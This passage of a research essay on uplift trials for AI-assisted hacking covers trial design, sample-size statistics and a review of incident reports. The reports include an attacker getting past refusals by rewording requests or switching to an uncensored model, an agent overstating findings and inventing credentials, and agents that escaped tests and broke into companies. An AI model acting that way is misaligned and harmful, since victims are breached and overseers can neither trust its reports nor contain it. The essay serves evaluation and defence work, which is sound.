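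Someone who doesn't know whether the participant found the flag should classify the drift. Otherwise researchers might unintentionally look harder for violations in sessions with inconvenient results. The guidelines advise listing violations with examples before the trial and having blinded reviewers apply the list. In the biology trial, an independent three-person committee that didn't know which arm participants were in decided who had met the attendance and use requirements.

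Frequent drift from the assigned condition is also a result. If a third of participants in the approval condition find a way around the prompts, the harness can't maintain the condition as specified, and another team would probably get a different mix of participants who follow the prompts and participants who bypass them.

### Can two teams build the same condition?

People who write a specification have trouble spotting what it leaves out, because they fill the gaps from memory. A direct test is to give the text and its files to a second team that had no part in the trial, and ask it to build the four conditions without contacting the original team. The second team records every question it has to answer by guessing, such as whether the clock stops when the model refuses.

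Both teams then test their versions in the same set of about 20 situations. In some, the agent lists a folder, runs a script, tries to reach a machine outside the range or proposes again a command that the participant has just refused. In others, the participant leaves for ten minutes, clicks "don't ask again" or presses the key that changes the mode. The set also includes a refusal by the model, a command that hangs and a network failure. The two versions should respond the same way in each situation, and any difference points to a missing or ambiguous line in the specification.

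After that, each team runs a small pilot, and the teams compare their logs on approval requests per run, actions per request, tokens used, and the share of time participants spend at the screen. Completion rates are less useful at this stage. With 20 people per team and a completion rate near 50%, the difference between teams has a margin of error of about 31 percentage points, so two different conditions could produce similar rates. The unsupervised condition is easier to compare because the teams can rerun the same instructions. With 100 independent runs each, the margin falls to about 14 points.

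The second team should use new accounts and freshly installed software. Otherwise, the two teams' versions may agree because their machines have the same saved permissions, which the text doesn't mention. Passing the test shows only that the text was sufficient on that date. Once the provider retires the model, a third team can still rebuild the rules but can't reproduce the treatment, because the treatment also depends on the model.

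The guidelines describe four levels of transparency. Researchers disclose what they did, then share the materials, then have an independent party verify that the materials are complete, and finally others repeat the work. This test, in which a second team builds the conditions from the text, is a demanding form of verification. If that team also ran the full trial, it would be a replication. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves studies.

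### Standard tasks

Two teams with identical conditions still can't easily compare their results if one uses a harder range. Practitioners proposed shared libraries of tasks, which several organisations would build together because each task is expensive to design. Aguirre and colleagues also recommend standard uplift benchmarks for offensive cyber operations, and tools for collecting the data. A shared task would be especially useful in this field because researchers have to recruit new people to study each new model, and it helps if at least the task stays the same.

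Hacking tasks are difficult to share, however, because once solutions circulate, participants can look them up and models may learn them in training. A library could publish the structure and difficulty of each range but generate new addresses, passwords and file locations for every trial. This would stop people from copying an answer, but they could still recognise the attack route. Practitioners suggested tiered access for sensitive details, with approved researchers seeing more than the public does.

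Standard tasks would also make differences in supervision easier to notice. If two teams reported 20% and 60% on the same range with the same model, readers would want to know what the participants had been allowed to do. But none of the 33 guidelines is devoted to the AI's degree of autonomy.

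## Randomizing the conditions and interpreting the differences

A trial with a control arm and all four AI conditions has five arms, which researchers can compare in ten pairs. Most teams can't recruit enough people to make all ten comparisons well, so they need to decide in advance which ones matter.

### Which comparison answers which question

| Comparison | What it estimates | A decision that depends on it |
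|---|---|---|
| One AI condition against the control arm | How much that kind of access helps | Whether a developer should release a model in that form |
| One AI condition against another | What a different way of working with AI adds or costs | Which condition a mandatory safety test should use |
| The same comparison among novices and among experts | Whether the better condition depends on skill | Which groups of attackers a government should prepare for |

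Suppose 30% of participants retrieve the file from the inner server in the control arm, 48% with per-action approval and 58% with goal-level direction. Uplift is then 18 percentage points with per-action approval and 28 with goal-level direction. A developer free to choose which condition to test could report the lower figure.

A large uplift over the control arm can also hide that people are holding the AI back. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But the models alone often did better than the novices using them.

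To compare two AI conditions, researchers should estimate the difference between them directly. Suppose approval raises success by 9 points over the control arm (95% confidence interval −2 to 20) and goal-level direction raises it by 12 (1 to 23). Only the effect of goal-level direction is statistically significant, but the two conditions differ by just 3 points (−8 to 14), so the trial provides almost no evidence that either is better.

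Chat and agent arms differ in tools as well as supervision, so only comparisons between arms that share a harness can isolate the effect of supervision. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes such an experiment, in which the same agent wrote messages for participants in every condition. Participants had to approve or edit every message, had to approve only potentially sensitive ones, or could only watch. Even there, the conditions differed in whether participants could edit messages. Approval and goal-level direction arms also differ in more than the level of supervision, because only goal-level direction allows takeovers. Researchers who want to measure the effect of approval prompts should allow takeovers in both arms or in neither.

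### Assigning people to arms

Random assignment makes the arms similar on average, but a trial that divides 60 experts among five arms could easily put 9 in one and 15 in another. Researchers can prevent this by randomizing experts and novices separately, in blocks. For example, each group of five experts who enrol could go to five different arms in random order. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends blocked randomization for trials with fewer than 500 people. It also advises measuring expertise in the subject and experience with AI before assignment. The staff who enrol people shouldn't know which arm comes next, or they might steer a promising participant towards the agent.

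### What people were assigned and what they did

An intention-to-treat analysis compares people by the condition they were assigned, regardless of what they then did. This preserves the similarity between arms that random assignment created, if researchers include everyone in the analysis.

Unfinished and withheld tasks complicated a METR (2026) trial in which software developers submitted their own tasks and a random draw determined whether they could use AI on each. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. METR concluded that its estimate probably understated how much AI helped. Hacking trials are less vulnerable to these problems because the researchers set the tasks, and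 a participant who leaves the control arm counts as not having found the flag.

Intention-to-treat estimates can be small even when a treatment works well for those who take it up. Suppose only 20% of participants in an approval arm review the agent's proposals, and reviewing raises their chance of success by 15 percentage points. The rest click "yes" every time and do as well as if the agent had never asked. The arm's success rate is then 0.2 × 15 = 3 points higher than that of an otherwise identical arm without approval prompts.

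Those 3 points are the right answer for a company deciding whether to switch prompts on, because its customers will click through them too. They are the wrong answer to the question of what an attentive supervisor adds. To estimate that, researchers can divide the difference in success between the arms by the difference in the share of people who received the treatment:

effect among those who adhered = (success in arm A − success in arm B) / (share treated in A − share treated in B)

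In the example, this gives 3 / 0.2 = 15 points. Strictly, the result applies to people who take the treatment when assigned to it and wouldn't otherwise.

The calculation assumes that being assigned to an arm makes no difference to people who don't take up the treatment. That is reasonable for a chatbot arm, since someone who never opens the chatbot works much as they would have in the control arm. The assumption fails for the approval arm, because everyone in it has to wait for the prompts, whether or not they read them. If the delay lowers everyone's result by 2 points, the approval arm does only 1 point better and the formula gives 5 instead of 15. If the delay lowers results by 4 points, the formula gives −5, as though careful review did harm. Dividing by 0.2 makes the error from the delay five times as large.

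The share who review is also hard to measure, and if the true figure were 10% instead of 20%, the estimate would double. The guidelines advise using intention-to-treat as the main analysis and the effect among those who adhered only as a sensitivity check, but even that use is doubtful for an approval arm.

Placebo prompts would be a better solution. In the comparison arm, the agent would show the same requests and wait for a click, but the only button would be "continue". Both arms would then have the delay, but people could refuse requests in only one of them. People who can't refuse will probably click faster, so the harness might have to add a few seconds to each placebo request.

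Careful reviewers may be more skilled or more patient to begin with, so comparing only them with the other arm could mix the effects of those traits with the effect of supervision.

### How many people a comparison needs

The number of people needed in each arm to compare two success rates, p₁ and p₂, is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

At the usual 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference. *Power analysis*, a methods guide, calls 80% the traditional threshold, and at that power z₂ is 0.84. To detect a difference between 30% and 48%, researchers need 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25) / 0.0324, or about 112 people per arm.

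| Success rates | Significance level | People per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 48% | 5% | 112 |
| 48% and 58% | 5% | 388 |
| 48% and 58% | 1.25%, to correct for four comparisons | 550 |
| 48% and 58% | 0.5%, the guidelines' threshold for new causal claims | 657 |
| 50% and 53% | 5% | about 4,350 |

With 224 people, a trial could therefore show that an agent with approval beats no AI, but it would need 776 to show that goal-level direction beats approval. It would need about 8,700 to detect the 3-point benefit of approval in the dilution example.

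The correction is necessary because each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so four comparisons could have up to a 20% chance of at least one. Dividing the significance level by four keeps the total at 5% or below. Correcting for multiple comparisons can change a study's conclusions. In the experiment by Yan, the group with standing rules blocked 14.5 points less of the agent's unrequested activity than a group whose agent had an automated reviewer. The confidence interval excluded zero, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

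A trial with two arms of about 78 people each, roughly the size of the trial by Aguirre and colleagues, can reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more. If it found no difference between two conditions, the confidence interval would still run from about −16 to +16 points. Researchers who want to show that two conditions are practically the same have to state beforehand how small a difference they would ignore, perhaps 5 points, and recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

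Most uplift studies are smaller still. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. If 110 people were divided among five arms, each arm would have 22 and the trial could detect only differences of nearly 40 points or more. Five arms of 550 would require 2,750 people.

### Does the ranking depend on skill?

Supervision can raise the success rate of one group and lower that of another without changing the average. Suppose novices succeed 40% of the time under approval and 50% in unsupervised runs, because their refusals mostly block useful actions. Experts succeed 75% of the time under approval and 65% in unsupervised runs, because their refusals prevent mistakes. With equal numbers of novices and experts, both arms average 57.5%, and researchers who ignored skill would conclude that supervision makes no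 difference.

Researchers have to test directly whether the effects on novices and experts differ. If they only test each group separately, a significant effect among experts and an insignificant one among novices may just mean that the trial had more experts. Testing the difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. For a 10-point difference, that would be roughly 3,100 people in two arms instead of 776. The reversal in the example is easier to detect because the effects differ by 20 points, and about 710 people would be enough.

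### Getting by with fewer people

Dropping arms is the simplest remedy. A team with 160 participants can learn something useful from two arms of 80 but very little from five arms of 32. With fewer arms, though, the team can't answer as many questions. Without a control arm, for example, it can compare two ways of using an agent but can't measure uplift.

If a team keeps all five arms and cares mainly about uplift, it can make the control arm larger, because every uplift estimate uses it. With 600 people, a control arm of 200 and four AI arms of 100 reduce the variance of each uplift estimate by 10% compared with five equal arms of 120. But the variance of comparisons between AI arms rises by 20%, so a larger control arm would be a mistake in a trial mainly about supervision.

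Measuring partial progress can reveal effects that completion rates miss. In the biology trial by Hong and colleagues, chatbots had no significant effect on completion, but a separate analysis of intermediate steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, across the tasks, that the chatbots had helped people progress. In a hacking trial, if the number of steps completed has a standard deviation of 2.5, about 100 people per arm are enough to detect a difference of one step. However, a person who completes seven of eight steps hasn't obtained the file, so a gain in steps is weaker evidence of danger than a gain in completions.

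Sperisen and colleagues found that a coding agent solved all of RAND's challenges, so all three agent conditions might score 100% on them. If so, measuring partial progress wouldn't distinguish those conditions, and completion time would be a better outcome. Time would also be safer to use than usual because every participant would have a completion time to include in the average. Researchers should record participants' active time separately from total time, because METR found that some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and then had trouble reporting how long the task had taken.

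Giving each person several tasks also reduces the number of people needed. With m tasks per person, researchers need (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m times as many people as with one task, where ρ measures how similar one person's results are across tasks, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.3, giving each person four tasks reduces the 388 people needed per arm to about 185.

This reduces the number of people needed, but not necessarily the total work. If each task takes a day, 185 people doing four tasks each work 740 days in total, compared with 388 days for 388 people doing one each. Short tasks avoid this problem. In Yan's experiment, the agent attempted the same seven unrequested actions with every participant within a few minutes. Participants' standing rules automatically allowed or blocked some of these actions, but all seven counted towards each person's result. With groups of 34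 and 35 people, the estimated difference had a margin of error of 12 points. By a rough calculation, the same precision with one unrequested action per person would have required about 130 people per group. But long intrusions cannot be repeated this quickly, and a trial of short challenges would provide little evidence on whether supervision helps an agent recover after hours of work.

### Crossover trials

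In a crossover trial, each participant works under two or more conditions, and researchers randomize the order. Comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation in skill. Shi and Ye (2023) show in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials* that a simple crossover with two conditions needs only (1 − ρ)/2 times as many people as a trial with separate arms, where ρ is the correlation between a person's results in the two periods. If ρ is 0.4, a crossover could compare rates of 48% and 58% with 233 people instead of the 776 needed with separate arms.

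The formula assumes that nothing carries over from one period to the next. Drug trials often wait between periods until the drug has left the body, but people can't unlearn a technique in a week. Frattini, Fucci and Vegas (2024), in *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments*, reviewed 67 experiments from papers that all cited the same guidelines on analysing crossovers. Only about 3% included carry-over in their statistical model.

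Shi and Ye call the problem behavioural carry-over when the first treatment changes how people act later. Suppose a chatbot adds 10 points in either period. People who have already used it do 4 points better when they later work without it, and 2 points better when they use it again. The usual crossover estimate is then (10 + 10 − 4 − 2) / 2 = 7 points, which understates the effect. Carry-over can also inflate the estimate. If people who have relied on an agent do 6 points worse without it afterwards, and nothing else carries over, the estimate rises to 13.

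It's safer to decide beforehand whether the second period will count than to test for carry-over and discard that period if the test finds any. Shi and Ye note that statisticians have criticised the testing procedure because the test often misses carry-over and the later analysis can produce too many false positives. The first period alone is an ordinary randomized trial, so researchers can always report it separately.

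A hacking crossover trial also needs a different range for each period, since participants will remember where the inner server was in the last one. The ranges should be about equally hard, and each should appear equally often with each condition. Four AI conditions would need four ranges and perhaps 32 hours of each person's time. *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials* (2024) adds that models of carry-over become more complex with more than two treatments.

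Zhang and colleagues used both designs. Ten people alternated between AI and no AI on written and multiple-choice biology tasks over two months, while 47 others worked under a single condition on long coding tasks, typically one each. The same division makes sense for hacking trials. A crossover could work well for comparing approval with goal-level direction on short challenges, once participants have practiced enough with both. It is a poor choice for comparing a chatbot with no AI on a long attack chain, because the chatbot may teach people much of what they need for the next chain.

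### Letting participants choose

A sixth arm could let participants choose their supervision level and change it at any time. This would measure the effect of offering all the options, which is closer to how people use commercial products. Researchers can fairly compare the whole arm with any other because they assign participants to it at random. If 52% of participants succeeded with a free choice and 58% with goal-level direction, people would on average be choosing badly.

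When teams choose their own level of supervision, sorting the results by level can't establish which level works best. For example, teams chose how to use AI in the 2025 standard track of CSAW, the student security contest. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* reports that the 17 teams that worked with a language model in conversation solved 2.7 challenges on average, the two with autonomous agents averaged 5.5, and the three that combined both approaches averaged 7.7.

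Autonomy may have helped, but teams that can build an agent are probably also better at solving challenges. The contest also gave them a reason to build one, offering up to 25% bonus credit for autonomous or customised systems. The paper acknowledges that the teams may have differed in experience and effort. Its averages include only the 22 of 38 teams that solved at least one challenge with valid evidence, so a team whose agent solved nothing would be left out. The best conversational team solved eight challenges, more than either agent team.

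When participants choose their own supervision level, success rates can differ between levels even if supervision has no effect. Suppose experts succeed 70% of the time and novices 30%, whatever the supervision level. Suppose also that a trial has equal numbers of each, and that 80% of experts but only 20% of novices choose goal-level direction, while everyone else chooses approval. People who chose goal-level direction would then succeed 62% of the time and people who chose approval 38%, a 24-point gap due entirely to skill.

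Adjusting for measured skill would remove part of such a gap, but people also choose a supervision level for reasons that no questionnaire covers. Some choices depend on how the run is going. A participant might start with approval and switch the prompts off once the agent is clearly on the right route. If runs were sorted by their final level, this one would count in favour of goal-level direction, although it was already succeeding under approval.

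Researchers can study preferences and still assign supervision levels at random by first asking everyone which level they would choose. Among people who preferred approval, those assigned to it and those assigned to goal-level direction would be similar on average, so the difference in their results could be attributed to the supervision level. Repeating the comparison among people who preferred goal-level direction would show whether each group does best with the level it prefers. Detecting a difference in this effect between the two groups would again take about four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

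## Which condition resembles what attackers do

Attackers can change how closely they supervise an agent from one hour to the next, so real attacks rarely match a single trial condition. Still, investigators have described what the person and the agent each did in several cases, in enough detail to identify the closest condition. Usually a person set goals and an agent carried them out, as under goal-level direction. Investigators did not describe an operator who approved every command in any of the cases below.

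### Five cases side by side

Anthropic investigated three of these cases because the attackers used its Claude models. Anthropic (2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and demand ransoms. Three months later, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) described spying by what Anthropic believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) includes a case about suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to publish it.

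The other two cases come from outside the company. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reconstructs a novice's attacks from his own session logs. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports on hackers who used a system called exploit_agent.

| | Extortion, August 2025 | Espionage, November 2025 | Novice, June 2026 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, September 2026 | exploit_agent, November 2026 |
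|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | One person doing the work of a team | Well-resourced state group | One man with little skill | Several criminals, some careless | Russian-speaking hackers |
| Who planned | The criminal directed the agent | People chose targets; Claude planned most steps | Mostly Claude, from vague instructions | Operators set general goals; agents chose the steps | The system |
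| Who executed | Claude Code | Claude Code, 80% to 90% of the tactical work | Claude Code, occasionally OpenAI's Codex | Agents, nearly all the work in one large theft | The system |
| Where humans decided | During the intrusions | At a few points in each intrusion | Targets and use of the data | Targets and how to profit | Nowhere during the attack |
| What failed | Anthropic disrupted the operation | False claims of success; few confirmed break-ins | His own secrecy; no sign that he made money | One operator exposed a server and access keys | Stealth |
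| Who reported it | Anthropic | Anthropic | OALABS | Anthropic | Google |
| Closest condition | Goal-level direction | Between per-action approval and goal-level direction | Goal-level direction | Goal-level direction, partly unsupervised | Unsupervised run |

### Novices

The novice broke into at least 14 companies but was careless about his own security. He ran his agents on a server he had broken into. The server's owner noticed, copied the novice's working folder, which contained more than 1,000 agent sessions, and passed it to OALABS. Help Net Security adds that the novice once asked Claude to edit his résumé, which included his full name and location.

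He often gave the agent little more than a target and a phrase like "recon this", and Claude chose and carried out the steps. This is goal-level direction, because he could send new instructions at any time. Claude refused nine times and Codex once, and he usually got past a refusal by rewording the request. He used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which were at least a generation behind the best models by the time OALABS published its analysis.

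The attacker's 14 breaches don't show what his success rate would be on a trial's range, because he could give up on a well-defended company and try another. If an agent had a 2% chance of breaking into any one company, an attacker who tried 700 companies would breach 14 on average. In a trial where everyone attacks the same network, the same person with the same agent would succeed 2% of the time. Researchers could reproduce some of the advantage of switching targets by letting participants in every arm choose among several ranges of varying difficulty.

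Other novices have achieved much less. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, analysed prompt logs and other files that attackers left behind. It found that skill largely determined what people could do with AI, and that novices built working tools but could hardly improve them. One man who wanted to flood servers with traffic relied on a model for all the programming. He seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but the model increasingly refused to help once it had built the basic tool. He ran the tool himself, so this case is closer to chat-only advice.

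The two investigations are compatible, because an agent that acts on the target can diagnose its own failures there. But OALABS studied one unusually well-documented man, and nobody knows how many novices tried the same thing and failed.

### Criminal groups

The extortion case affected at least 17 organisations, with ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000, according to The Japan Times (2025). Anthropic has described the human supervision in this case in two ways. OODA Loop quotes Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, as saying that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, Anthropic contrasted the case with the espionage campaign and wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop", directing operations.

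Both descriptions could be accurate if the agent took part in every stage while a person steered it. The case would then count as goal-level direction. If "end-to-end" meant that nobody steered the agent, the case would count as an unsupervised run, but the November account rules that out.

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates steered their agents less. They typically gave an agent a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password could open, and let it work until it finished. They often didn't understand the victim's systems themselves. One affiliate used access to a software company to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In a related step, agents collected login data from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Having a person approve each command would have slowed that work greatly.

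Some criminals work in ways that match more than one condition. A Russian-speaking actor in the same Anthropic report ran a workflow in which the operator defined the scope for each target and agents did the work. The actor also ran a separate system that attacked live websites without human supervision. A trial with fixed arms would require this person to give up one of the two methods, while a free-choice arm would allow both.

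Talos found an operator whose methods fall between per-action approval and goal-level direction. The operator had approved 121 command patterns in advance, so the agent could run any matching command without asking. Many ordinary users of coding agents write similar rules. In a trial, this would be an approval arm with approval partly disabled, and its results would depend on which commands each participant put on the list.

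Talos also describes Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran several campaigns from start to finish over some months without human action. Its operators compromised systems mainly in Southeast Asia. These campaigns match the unsupervised condition, although the toolkit's builders had written their planning into it beforehand, as numbered playbooks for more than a dozen specialised agents. A trial participant who writes a 200-word instruction contributes far less planning.

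### State operators

In the espionage campaign, Claude worked alone except at a few points for each target, when people decided whether to move from surveying a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to go further, and what data to take and keep.

None of the four conditions fits this pattern. The pattern corresponds to the approver role in the scale by Feng and colleagues, and to the possible fifth arm in which an agent asks for approval only before consequential actions. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, an independent analysis by the think tank IAPS, similarly calls the agent "semi-autonomous" and describes the humans as having moved from operators to supervisors.

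Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work is harder to interpret. The company based it on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, but "work" could mean commands, hours or stages of an attack. Anthropic also gives working times for two parts of the campaign. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to 20 minutes. The person's share of the time was therefore between about 1% and 14%.

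Those minutes could still have decided the outcome. Suppose an intrusion takes 200 commands and a person makes three decisions. The person has acted in 1.5% of the steps, but a wrong decision at any of the three could end the intrusion or expose it. The percentage of work a person does therefore doesn't measure how much their decisions affect the outcome. A trial can measure that by comparing this arm with an otherwise identical one in which the AI never asks a person to decide.

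Several security experts doubted the report. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the report "a marketing stunt". Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces defenders could use to look for the same attackers. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do what nobody else could. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) notes that many in the industry found the AI's actual role unclear.

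Tentler's objection now looks the weakest, since the agent that outscored nine of ten professionals in the study by Lin and colleagues used models from the same year. Beaumont's complaint about the 2025 report was fair, though Anthropic's 2026 report publishes indicators for several of its cases. These indicators help confirm that an intrusion happened, but they don't show how much of it a person directed, so outsiders still can't check the 80% to 90% figure.

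Later espionage cases mix levels of human supervision. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking actor who targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Other investigators link this actor to a Russian state group. A person made each targeting decision and otherwise mostly revised the agents' instructions, but scheduled jobs collected victims' stored files with no human involvement.

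A group of Chinese speakers, two of them undergraduates, let agents search for software flaws and collect public documents while its members were away, but the members took part more directly in breaking into networks. Perhaps they left agents alone where mistakes mattered little and supervised them where a mistake could expose the operation. If so, a trial that tested only intrusions would overstate how closely these operators supervise agents over a whole campaign. The criminal who let agents attack live websites unsupervised evidently judged the risk differently.

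### Checking what the agents claim

During the espionage campaign, Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check every claimed result. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems under simulated attack, concludes in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that this slowed the campaign.

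Attackers have since built some of the checking into their workflows. The Russian-speaking criminal's operator-directed workflow added findings to a report only after a further test showed that the access worked. The Chinese speakers instructed their agents to require evidence. Both arrangements still need human judgement, but they could reduce the number of false claims a person has to sort through.

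Some operators notice false results without knowing how to fix them. Talos describes a bulk emailer with little programming skill who questioned a report showing that all 2,050 messages had been delivered. He knew enough about email to find this implausible and told the AI to diagnose its own work.

A CTF's flag does this checking automatically, so a trial that relies on flags understates the value of a knowledgeable supervisor. Researchers could instead ask participants to submit a short list of what they obtained, and deduct points for false entries. For a fair comparison, participants in an unsupervised arm would have to submit the agent's list unedited, while those in the other arms could correct theirs.

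### What incident reports leave out

Investigators can describe only the attacks that somebody noticed. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that Claude broke into three companies during tests that went wrong, and that two of them hadn't noticed. Three companies are too few to estimate a detection rate, but many break-ins by criminals probably go unnoticed too. OALABS learned of its novice only because he had left his files on somebody else's server.

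Detection may also depend on the level of supervision. Otto reports that the tools Google studied traded stealth for speed and left noisy traces. Suppose people direct 60 of 100 attacks and agents run the other 40 unsupervised, and that defenders detect 10% of the directed attacks and 30% of the unsupervised ones. Defenders would then know of six directed attacks and 12 unsupervised ones, so unsupervised attacks would make up two-thirds of the known cases but only 40% of all attacks. If skilled people used unsupervised agents more discreetly than others, the known cases would instead underrepresent unsupervised attacks.

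An AI company sees only what people do with its own models. A lone hacker who broke into nine Mexican government agencies used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, according to Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*. Each company's records would show only part of that operation. Irregular notes that a careful group could spread its work across several providers so that none sees a campaign. Models that run on the attacker's own computer leave no records with any provider. Talos saw one attacker switch to an uncensored model when the first one refused.

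A company that sees only part of an attack can overestimate or underestimate how much a human supervised it. If someone plans an attack with one company's chatbot and carries it out with another company's agent, the second company may see few instructions to its agent, and it won't see the hours of planning behind them.

Most of the reporting companies also have something to sell. Anthropic ends its espionage report by arguing that the abilities the attackers exploited make Claude crucial for defence. Dekel and Fakterman's *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (2026) describes campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents with standard tools, and its web page lists related products from their employer, Palo Alto Networks. Irregular sells the kind of simulation it recommends. These interests give companies a reason to present attacks as new and alarming, but they don't make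 the facts false. Anthropic also made disclosures that reflect badly on its product, reporting that its safeguards had failed for a time and that its model had invented results.

Governments have less to gain commercially. The Hacker News reports in *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) that Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks with AI agents. Four were successful, and two were against operators of critical infrastructure. This is good evidence from outside companies' own reports that such attacks happen, but the count doesn't show how closely people supervised the agents.

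The word "autonomous" is also an unreliable guide to how closely people supervised an attack. Anthropic used it for a campaign in which people approved each main stage. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covers three campaigns that the security company TrendAI divides into autonomous and AI-assisted. The number of agents doesn't help classify them, since one person could direct 44 agents closely or leave a single agent alone for a week. Anthropic's 2026 report is more useful because it describes a range of supervision, from conversation with Claude to scheduled jobs that nobody watches.

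Investigators could make cases much easier to compare by reporting how many messages a person sent after launching the agent, which actions waited for approval, and how long the agent worked between human inputs. Session logs like those OALABS recovered contain most of this information.

"Uplift" means something different in incident reports than in trials. Anthropic uses it for how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth. An incident has no control arm, so investigators have to estimate what the attacker would have done without AI. Incident reports can help researchers decide which conditions to test, but they can't replace a controlled comparison.

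### Autonomous attacks before and after the Safety Report

In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of experts, concluded that autonomous attacks remained limited. TechInformed quotes its finding that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported". The report said this was because AI systems could not reliably carry out long sequences of attack steps without humans. In research settings, agents had run irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and failed to recover from simple errors.

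This was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time. The best-known case was the espionage campaign, which had needed people at its main decision points. According to the same report, agents couldn't yet perform tasks such as planning and booking travel, because they failed more often as tasks got longer.

Within nine months, both the finding and the reason for it were out of date. On AISI's hardened range, newer models completed a long intrusion alone every time. Nolan (2026) reports in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer* that the agents behind July's attack on Hugging Face also broke into a customer's systems at a second technology company. Those agents had escaped from a test, so their attacks are evidence of what models can do on real networks but not of how criminals work.

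*Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a framework, documented in Google's November report, that exploited flaws without human input. Software makers had already released fixes for these flaws, so the attack worked only against systems whose owners hadn't installed them. This is less impressive than breaking into a well-maintained network, but many organisations are slow to install updates.

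Researchers can therefore no longer leave out an unsupervised arm on the grounds that no attacker works that way, but a handful of reports doesn't show that most attackers do.

### Three answers to what a trial should match

A trial could match what the typical attacker does now, the most effective method that attacker could use, or the method attackers will probably use by the time somebody acts on the results. Each choice leads to a different treatment arm.

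The best evidence on how attackers ordinarily misuse AI is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 80% had used Claude Code, so agents were already the normal tool. But 69% had used AI to develop tools, mostly malicious software, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

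The typical attacker in this group therefore used an agent for preparation. If the agent worked only on the attacker's own computer and a person then carried out the attack, none of the agent conditions fits. The case meets the definition of chat-only advice, because the AI couldn't act on the target, but the AI did far more than give advice. A trial could reproduce this by giving participants in one arm a coding agent that can build and test tools but can't reach the range or a copy of it. The tasks would also have to include some preparation, because the agent would have little to do if the range already had all the tools installed.

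Matching typical behaviour makes sense for a government that wants to know how many more attacks to expect. It also keeps researchers from building a trial around a method that almost nobody uses. But most of the harm may come from unusual attackers. Suppose 95 of 100 attackers each cause one unit of damage and the other five cause 50 units each. Those five would cause 72% of the damage, and we would learn little about them from a trial of typical behaviour.

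The description of "typical" is also uncertain and changing. Guru and colleagues included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and that had enough detail to classify. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, partly because more people used AI for work inside networks. Better detection may also have contributed.

In their results, attackers who used only the chat interface, only the coding agent or only direct programming access had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. This doesn't show that the choice of arm is unimportant, because people chose their own interface and the score doesn't measure how often attacks succeeded. It combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Two interfaces could attract equally worrying people and still give them very different chances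 of retrieving a file from a range.

Attackers can use the most effective method within reach, even if most others use AI differently, and one success may be enough for serious harm. Public attack frameworks now give anyone who downloads them much of what the espionage group had to build for itself. A developer deciding whether to release a model therefore has good reason to ask what a determined novice could achieve after finding the best available set-up.

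Researchers need to define what is "within reach" of an attacker before the trial, including how much money, time and training the attacker has. Some attackers run agents on stolen accounts, so even a model that costs hundreds of dollars per attack may be within a poor novice's reach. Participants would need practice with a good harness, and the trial would include at least one arm with goal-level direction and one where the agent runs unsupervised. Per-action approval could be tested only in a pilot, unless experts might gain from it.

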